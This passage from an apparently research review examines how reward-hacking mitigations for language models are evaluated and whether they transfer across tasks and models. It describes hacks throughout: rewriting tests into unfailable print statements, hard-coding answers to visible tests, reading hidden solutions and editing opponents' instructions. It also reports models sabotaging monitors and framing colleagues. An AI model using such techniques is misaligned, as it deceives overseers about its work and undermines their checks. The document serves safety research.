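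In one image-generation study, the held-out scores change the conclusion. In *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) train Stable Diffusion 3.5 to render text correctly, using pairs of images in which one is preferred over the other for its text. They then measure text accuracy and three scores that they didn't train on. GenEval tests whether the image matches the objects in the prompt, while HPSv3 and UniReward are learned scorers.

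FlowDPO trains the model to favor the preferred image over the rejected one. It raised text accuracy by 18.6% but lowered GenEval by 27.0%. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is simpler and trains only on the preferred images. ThermoDPO, the paper's proposed method, combines the two ideas. The held-out averages below are calculated from the paper's results.

| Method | Text accuracy | Average of the three held-out scores | Average of all four |
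|---|---|---|---|
| FlowDPO | +18.6% | −17.6% | −8.6% |
| FlowDPO with a KL penalty | +55.9% | −0.3% | +13.8% |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | +25.4% | +9.0% | +13.1% |
| ThermoDPO | +47.5% | +5.5% | +16.0% |

Han and colleagues emphasize the average in the last column, where their method is best. But that average includes text accuracy, which all four methods were trained to improve. On the held-out scores alone, rejection-sampling fine-tuning does better, and FlowDPO with a KL penalty shows no gain. ThermoDPO may still be the best choice for someone who mainly wants correct text, since it improves text accuracy much more and still raises every held-out score.

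These results come from one setting of how strongly the prompt steers the image. FlowDPO looks much less harmful with weaker steering, where it raised HPSv3 by 33% and UniReward by 7% and lowered GenEval by only 8%, compared with the original model at the same setting. As in the GSM8K experiment, how the model generates its outputs can matter as much as the choice of evaluator.

Han and colleagues also asked people to compare images for 30 prompts. People generally preferred ThermoDPO's images for visual quality, while its text accuracy was about the same as that of the other methods. Thirty prompts is a small sample, but human judgments don't depend on the automatic scorers' formulas.

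### Testing what a judge responds to

Instead of adding a second judge, researchers can alter an answer and see which changes affect the first judge's score. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, make two sets of altered copies. One set changes only the format, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points. The other changes the content, by paraphrasing it or extracting the key information, and keeps the format. The effect of each kind of change is the original score minus the average score of the altered copies, and the test statistic is

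format share = format effect / (format effect + content effect)

In one example, the judge gave 8.1 out of 10 to a clear summary that people rated 7.9. The format effect was 0.08 and the content effect was 0.15, so format made up 35% of the combined effect. In another, the judge gave 8.2 to a repetitive answer full of bullet points and headers, but people rated it only 5.1. The format effect was 0.31 and the content effect was −0.12, so the format share was 163%.

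The share is defined as a number between 0 and 1, but a negative content effect takes it outside that range. If the content effect were negative and slightly larger in size than the positive format effect, the share would be a large negative number and the test would miss an obvious case.

For game-playing and robotics agents, the equivalent test changes features that an agent might exploit, such as the physics of the simulation. A score that disappears after a tiny change in the physics probably came from exploiting a bug.

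| | Human-labeled cases | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games, robotics and similar environments | 2,156 | 78.4% | 81.7% |
| Language models | 1,200 | 74.2% | 78.6% |

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that the test catches. The language-model figures are somewhat too high because they match the best of the eight combinations of task and judge. The simple average across all eight is 72% precision and 76% recall.

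Errors of this size can hide much of a mitigation's effect. Akter and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 6.2% for the language-model test. If h is the true share of answers that exploit the judge, then

flagged share = 0.786 × h + 0.062 × (1 − h)

A mitigation that cut h from 20% to 2% would lower the flagged share only from 20.7% to 7.6%. The tenfold improvement would look like less than a threefold one because most of the remaining flags would be false. Researchers can solve the equation for h, but only if the error rates are the same in both conditions, and training may change them.

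The method also tracks how well the judge agrees with people. Over ten checkpoints, the correlation between GPT-4's scores and human scores fell from 0.84 to 0.61. The researchers interpret this as increasing exploitation. Their alarm went off a median of three checkpoints before people noticed a decline in quality. But correlation can also fall when answers become more alike in quality. If the spread in true quality halved and the judge's errors stayed the same size, a correlation of 0.84 would drop to 0.61 without any exploitation. The fall in human preference for the model's answers is therefore stronger evidence of exploitation than the fall in correlation.

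A stress test can find a weakness only if someone thought to vary the feature that triggers it. Changing bullet points into paragraphs won't reveal that a judge is swayed by a confident tone. When Akter and colleagues used the alarms to adjust training, the detector became part of the training process and could no longer measure the outcome. They measured it with human preferences, which improved by 8.3 percentage points.

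### Checking a sample by hand

People can't read every answer from every training run, and Casper and colleagues note that developers with limited budgets must trade off the quality of human feedback against its quantity. But evaluating a mitigation takes far fewer judgments than training a model. In Akter and colleagues' experiments, human checks were needed at only 4.2% of checkpoints and took about 25 minutes per training run. Those 25 minutes don't include the initial calibration, and three people labeled each of the 1,200 language-model cases.

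A small audit can also correct a cheap evaluator. The evaluator scores all the answers, people score a random sample of them, and the average difference in the sample gives the correction:

corrected average = evaluator's average on all answers + average of (human score − evaluator's score) in the sample

Suppose an evaluator accepts 70% of 10,000 answers. People check 200 of them and find that the evaluator wrongly accepted 24 and wrongly rejected 4. The correction is (4 − 24)/200, or −10 points, so the corrected estimate is 60%. Its standard error is about 2.5 points, compared with 3.5 points for the 200 human judgments alone. If the human judgments are correct, the correction removes the inflation from shared errors without requiring a value for ρ.

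Each condition needs its own sample of answers from its trained model, because the evaluator's bias may be much larger in the unmitigated run. The checkers shouldn't know which condition an answer came from. With 200 checks per condition and errors like those above, the difference between two conditions has a standard error of about 3.6 points, which is small enough to detect a true difference of 10 points but not one of 3.

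Human evaluators also make mistakes, and if the reward came from human preferences, a second group of similar people may make the same ones. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people checking summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. It therefore makes sense to spend a limited budget on fewer but more careful checks by people who can consult sources or run the code.

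For some tasks, even experts can't reliably tell a good answer from a bad one, so an audit can't supply a true reward. A higher score then shows only that the evaluator prefers the new answers. Researchers can test the mitigation on similar tasks where people or programs can check the answers, but they have to assume it works the same way on the original tasks.

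## Whether a result carries over to other tasks, models and production training

A mitigation that works in one experiment may fail in the next. Suppose a penalty stops a small model from writing fake `run_tests()` functions on LeetCode problems. A developer who wants to use the penalty elsewhere needs to know whether it still works:

- on new problems, such as harder LeetCode problems with the same loophole
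- with a new loophole, such as a file of answers that the model can read
- on a new kind of task, such as giving medical advice
- with a new model

An experiment on one synthetic task with one model does not test whether its result carries over to other tasks, other models or production training. Any new problems it tests are usually about as hard as those in training.

Either the trained model or the training method can carry over to another task. To test the model, a developer can train it with a penalty on one task and see whether it hacks on another. To test the method, the developer can use the same penalty in a new training run on the other task. The results may differ because the penalty might teach a model only to leave `test.py` alone. That model could still exploit other loopholes, but the penalty might work well on those loopholes if the developer applied it to them directly.

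### Harder and easier problems

A fake test function works on any LeetCode problem, so new problems of similar difficulty are an easy test of whether a result carries over. A change in difficulty matters more, as Wong and colleagues found with harder and easier problem sets.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, found that the effect of difficulty depends on the model. They trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B on LeetCode problems and gave them access to the function that tests their code. Hacking came in two waves for both models, across five seeds. In roughly the first ten training steps, the models often rewrote the tests but kept real checks in them, which their own code then failed. The models went back to honest attempts until about step 25, then started rewriting the tests again, this time replacing the checks with print statements that can't fail. If the experiment had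 stopped at step 20, hacking would have appeared to be declining.

When trained on easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and had no second wave of hacking. Llama-3.2-3B solved fewer of them and went back to hacking. Easier training problems would therefore look like an effective mitigation if tested only on Phi-4-mini, but a failure if tested only on Llama-3.2-3B.

Difficulty has a similar effect on models that have finished training. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* tested five released models on three puzzles at five levels of difficulty. For example, it made the word game Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses. Most of the models hacked more as the puzzles got harder. So a mitigation's success on problems a model can mostly solve is weak evidence that it will work on problems the model usually fails.

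### New loopholes

*Investigating reward hacking*, from EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, tests whether a model that has learned some exploits will use others. The researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind has its own flawed checker, and a secure checker supplies the true reward. They fine-tuned models on 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit, then tested them on the other 13. The table shows roughly how often each model used those other exploits.

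| Model | Asked to look for exploits | Not asked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 35% | Under 5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 35% | 25% |

The two models were equally able to find new exploits, but only GPT-OSS often used them without being asked. If a researcher taught Qwen 3 some exploits, applied a mitigation and then tested it on new ones, the mitigation would seem to generalize almost perfectly, because Qwen 3's hacking hardly spreads to new exploits even without the mitigation. The test therefore needs a model whose hacking does spread when no mitigation is applied. Testing the mitigated model with and without a request to hack would also show whether the mitigation had removed its ability to hack or only its tendency to do so unasked.

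These results come from supervised fine-tuning, and hacking may spread differently in reinforcement learning. EleutherAI first tried reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all. In one run, the gap between the flawed and secure checkers' scores grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. Much of that gap came from genuine but buggy attempts that a flawed checker had let through.

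*Hack-Verifiable Environments* responds to the habit of testing for hacking on one fixed task. It adds a simulated file system to 21 text-based games and plants opportunities for four kinds of hack in it. A model can read a hidden solution, exploit a bug in the game's code, read its opponent's instructions or edit what the opponent sees. Software records each hack. For four of the twelve models, the table gives the share of three-game sessions with at least one hack.

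| Model | Hidden solution | Bug in the code | Reading instructions | Editing instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60.0% | 5.7% |
| Average of all twelve | 12.7% | 34.8% | 17.5% | 3.8% |

The paper concludes that a model's hacking in one setting doesn't predict its hacking in another, but noise could be hiding a real correlation. Across the twelve models, the hacking rates for hidden solutions and for planted bugs have a correlation of 0.01. However, each model played only 25 sessions with a planted bug, five in each of five games. With that few sessions, a rate of 35% has a standard error of almost 10 points, and the models' rates vary only a little more than sampling error alone would produce.

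The two-player games give better evidence. Both hacks were available in the same games, and GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions much more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro did but edited them much less often. If the models differed only in their general tendency to hack, the same model should have done both more often. A mitigation that stops one kind of hack may therefore do little about another, but the benchmark compares released models and doesn't test any training mitigation directly.

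### From arithmetic to programming

Khalifa and colleagues tested whether models that had learned to hack arithmetic puzzles would also hack ordinary programming problems. The rates below are shares of the answers that pass the visible tests.

| Model | HumanEval, before puzzle training | HumanEval, after reinforcement learning | LeetCode, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 38% | 14% |
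| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3% (after fine-tuning) | 17% | 10% |

Qwen2.5-7B had learned to replace the checking function on the puzzles, but on HumanEval the hacks were answers fitted to the visible tests. For example, one problem asks for the largest number smaller than n that divides n evenly. The visible tests use only 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1, so the model wrote a function that always returns 1. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit the proxy, rather than just one technique.

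Their conclusion is plausible, but the new task closely resembled the old one. As in the old task, the HumanEval prompt includes a solution file and a test file, and the model must return both in the same format. The prompt also states that the model will be rewarded only if the test passes. The same model might hack less with a different prompt. Training on puzzles may also have made the models worse at programming, and so less able to pass without hacking. A model trained on the filtered examples with the same reinforcement learning would have been a useful control, but the paper reports the programming tests only for models trained with penalties.

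The effect of penalties during puzzle training carried over to coding tasks. As the penalty increased, Qwen2.5-7B's hacking rate fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode. The HumanEval rate had been 3% before training, so the penalty removed about two-thirds of the increase but still left the rate five times as high as it was originally.

More honest passes can't easily explain the change, though they could also lower these rates, which are shares of passing answers. If the number of hacks had stayed the same, the model would have needed 2.5 times as many passing answers on HumanEval for the rate to drop to 15%. This is impossible if the unpenalized model already passed the visible tests on more than 40% of problems. On LeetCode, it would have needed more than four times as many, which is hard to believe after training on arithmetic puzzles.

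The penalty therefore almost certainly reduced hacking on the new tasks. But the results don't include how many problems the models solved there, so we can't tell whether the penalty preserved programming ability. Wu and Tang measured correctness on new tasks, HumanEval and MBPP (another set of programming problems), but measured hacking only on LeetCode.

### From programming to medicine and biography

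Wong and colleagues tested whether the lessons from their coding experiments would help when they trained the same model on other tasks. They started with a simple penalty from each monitor, then lowered the threshold for flagging an answer, replaced the hardest training problems with easier ones, and used a more capable judge. With the probe, they also screened out flagged answers instead of penalizing them. Each condition had ten seeds. The differences below are relative to unmitigated training.

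| Task and monitor | Hacking with the simple penalty | Hacking after the changes | Performance after the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice, probe | No reduction | −22.4 points | −1.2 points |
| Medical advice, judge | Some reduction | −23.2 points | No measured loss |
| Biography, probe | No reduction | −9 points | 1.46 → 1.36 |
| Biography, judge | No reduction | −86.2 points | 1.46 → 1.25 |

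In the medical task, hacking means agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. Both improved monitors reduced hacking to the level of the loophole-free baseline, and each change contributed.

The probe's success there is surprising because it was a poor detector. At its original threshold, it caught 18% of hacks and flagged 10% of honest answers. At the lower threshold, it caught 75% of hacks but flagged 48% of honest answers. Training could discard nearly half of the honest answers with little loss of performance, but penalizing that many would be much riskier.

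The biography results are less consistent. Eliminating hacking took both the lower threshold and the improved judge. The probe had caught 68% of hacks in a labeled dataset but only about 30% of those that emerged during training. Even after the changes, the reference text supported 11% of claims, the same share as without any mitigation. Easier training problems and screening, which had helped in medicine, made the biography probe slightly worse.

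The combined biography score can reward invented facts, so a lower total doesn't necessarily mean worse biographies. In the medical task, the same judge, with the same instructions, provides both the training reward and the performance score, so both would rise if the model learned to exploit the judge's errors. People agreed with this judge on 96% of 50 answers, which is reassuring, but a sample that small could easily miss a rare exploit.

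Applying the lessons also required some knowledge of the new tasks, because the team chose the probes' thresholds using labeled hacks from the medical and biography environments. A developer who had never seen the new hack would not have those labels. The researchers suggest instead choosing a threshold from the false-alarm rate in the first 15 to 20 training steps, before hacking becomes common.

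### New models

Wong and colleagues used only Qwen3-4B, and they caution that larger models may behave in more sophisticated ways. Other experiments show that models of similar size can respond very differently to the same training.

Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned several models on the same puzzle solutions, including the few hacks from o4-mini. During reinforcement learning, hacking peaked at 80% to 90% for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, stayed below 20% for Llama-3.2-3B and remained near zero for Llama-3.1-8B. A developer who used Llama-3.1-8B to test filtering out the hacked examples would have seen no difference.

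Llama-3.2-3B's resistance also depended on the data. In a further experiment, the researchers fine-tuned it on 2,000 solutions, replacing 5%, 10% or 20% of them with hacks. Hacking then rose to about 80% in all three cases. The 5% dataset contained only 100 hacks, compared with almost 200 in the original data, but they made up a larger share. Qwen2.5-3B leveled off at about 19% with the 5% dataset and around 50% with the other two. A filter that misses a few hacks might therefore be good enough for one model and inadequate for another.

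The evidence doesn't show that some model families are consistently more prone to hacking than others, so researchers can't rely on testing mitigations only on the worst family. GPT-OSS 20B used new exploits more readily than Qwen 3 in EleutherAI's experiments. But in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), neither the 20-billion-parameter nor the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model learned to hack after being given documents about the available exploits, while two Olmo models did. That difference may not be due to model family, because the GPT-OSS models had already been through OpenAI's full training and the Olmo models had not.

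The 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model hacked in every unmitigated run on Wong and colleagues' hard problems, but larger Qwen 3 models barely learned to hack in EleutherAI's environment. Whether a model hacks seems to depend on the combination of model, loophole and earlier training, so researchers need a new unmitigated run for each model.

### What four mitigation papers tested

A fourth paper on mitigations, *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), uses mathematics tasks. The researchers first train a model briefly on clean examples and record the main directions in which its weights change. During reinforcement learning, they allow updates only along those directions, on the theory that hacking requires the weights to move in other directions. The table compares what the four papers tested. These papers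 are a small selection of the work in this field.

| Paper | Tasks | Loopholes | Models given mitigations | Seeds | Held-out measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khalifa and colleagues | Arithmetic puzzles; trained models also tested on programming | Editable problem and test files | Qwen2.5-7B; Qwen3-8B for inoculation prompting | Not stated | Exact check of the arithmetic; hacking rate only on programming |
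| Wong and colleagues | Programming, medical advice, biographies | One per task | Qwen3-4B | 10 | Original tests; agreement with a physician; combined writing score |
| Wu and Tang | Programming | Editable test function | Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.2-3B | 5 for the pattern of hacking | Tests the model can't edit, on three sets of problems |
| Deng and colleagues | Mathematics | One, in the prompt | Qwen2.5-3B | Not stated | Correct answers with the loophole removed |

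None of these papers tests all four kinds of transfer for one mitigation, and none applies a mitigation to a model with more than 8 billion parameters. Wong and colleagues test the widest range of tasks but use only one model. Wu and Tang use two models. They chose the strength of their mitigation using Phi-4-mini and kept it for Llama-3.2-3B, so the Llama results also test whether the setting transfers.

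Even a large effect can be hard to interpret without tests on new tasks or models. Deng and colleagues report that true reward peaked at 0.505 under ordinary training, then fell to zero by the end of the second pass through the training data. With their method, it was still between 0.51 and 0.53 at that point. A developer who stopped ordinary training at its peak would have had a model almost as good, but would have needed a trustworthy measure of true reward to know when to stop. The method is therefore still useful when no such measure is available.

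If the paper's batch size counts answers rather than questions, two passes through the data take about 190 training steps. According to the paper, two of the three versions of the method remained free of hacking for about 200 steps, so the final true rewards come from just before the end of that period. The third version, which restricts updates the most, didn't reach the same level of hacking within 400 steps. The results therefore show that the method delays hacking, but not that it prevents it in longer training or on other tasks.

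### Evidence from production training

Production training involves larger models, many more tasks and loopholes that nobody planted. Anthropic studied it in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), using its own coding environments. According to Golechha and colleagues, the paper's main result is that models that learned to hack the coding tasks also behaved badly in unrelated tests.

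Wider misbehavior is an important outcome, but measuring it can't replace measuring the hacking rate and the true reward on programming tasks. A mitigation could prevent the wider misbehavior while the model kept hacking as often as before, which is roughly how inoculation prompting is meant to work.

Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the result with open models because outsiders have neither Claude's weights nor the details of Anthropic's training. They added three loopholes to a set of programming problems. In some runs, the prompt described the hacks and told the model not to use them. In others, they first trained the model on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the hacks. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning and ran six tests of misbehavior.

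Hacking was easy to reproduce in most of these set-ups, but the misbehavior was not. For each of the four runs in which the model learned to hack after training on the documents, the table shows the average over all six tests and the results of the two tests that contributed most to it.

| Run | Average | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
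| Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

In the first run, one test accounts for more than four-fifths of the average, so a mitigation that affected only that test would appear to nearly solve the problem.

The researchers also trained baseline models in the same way but with the hacks disabled. Olmo 32B misbehaved significantly more after learning to hack than its baseline did. The increase was less clear for the 7B model because its baseline also behaved somewhat worse after training. Some of the change therefore came from training in general, and the researchers would have attributed all of it to hacking if they had compared only with the original model.

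Even the evaluator didn't transfer well. The original tests used judges suited to Claude, and with smaller models these judges often counted gibberish or confusion as misbehavior. Golechha and colleagues replaced them with a single stricter judge, so the misbehavior rates in the two studies aren't directly comparable.

Inoculation prompting was tested on Olmo 7B using six versions of the prompt, with one run each. The model learned to hack with every version. Misbehavior on the two tests in the table was highest with inoculation prompts, which are meant to reduce it. But two runs that differed only in their seeds scored 65% and 39% on one of those tests, so one run per prompt is not enough to rank the six prompts. The experiment also did not measure how well the models could program. It does not show whether inoculation prompting works in production training.

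### Comparing released models

Released models have been through production training, and anyone can test them. In Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6%, compared with 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek built both from the same base model and trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because V3 went through some too and the two models also differ in their fine-tuning data and rewards. It is also unclear whether R1-Zero is more likely to take shortcuts or just better at finding them.

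The same problem arises with successive models from one company. On *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, GPT-5-Codex hacked in 23.3% of sessions on average and GPT-5.4 in 8.5%. The two won almost the same share of the games in which they didn't hack, so a difference in skill doesn't obviously explain the drop. OpenAI may have found a better mitigation, but it presumably changed many other things between the two models, and we can't tell from the scores which change mattered.

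A developer can also search its model's answers for hacks after training, as Poolside did for its Laguna models. This can reveal loopholes that nobody expected. But if the developer used a penalty during training and finds hacks in 2% of answers, only a training run without the penalty could show how much it helped, and few developers can afford one at production scale.

### The case for small tasks

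Small tasks are artificial, as the researchers who build them admit. Wu and Tang point out that a developer could usually stop a model from editing its tests, which would be simpler than their mitigation. Some researchers try to keep the hacking itself natural. EleutherAI, for example, chose not to prompt its models to hack during reinforcement learning because this seemed too unlike real training.

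The best argument for small tasks is that researchers can change one thing at a time and run every baseline, whereas with production models almost everything changes at once. If two conditions differ only in the penalty, repeated runs give good evidence of the penalty's effect, at least in that environment.

Small tasks can also help explain why a result should carry over. Easier problems might reduce hacking because the model gets more reward from correct answers, or because they differ in some other way. Wu and Tang separated these explanations by keeping the problems the same and limiting how many correct answers could contribute to each update. As they lowered the limit from 50 to 10, both models returned to hacking sooner. This is much stronger evidence that too little reward from correct answers drives hacking than a comparison of different problem sets would be.

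A developer can check a large training run for such a cause, even without repeating the run, by measuring how often the model solves its problems honestly. The cause may still matter less in that run, or something else may outweigh it, as the biography task suggests. Production evidence is more useful for choosing which hacks to study. Wong and colleagues, for example, based their three environments on failures that others had reported, including models that tampered with tests and a chatbot that agreed too readily with its users.
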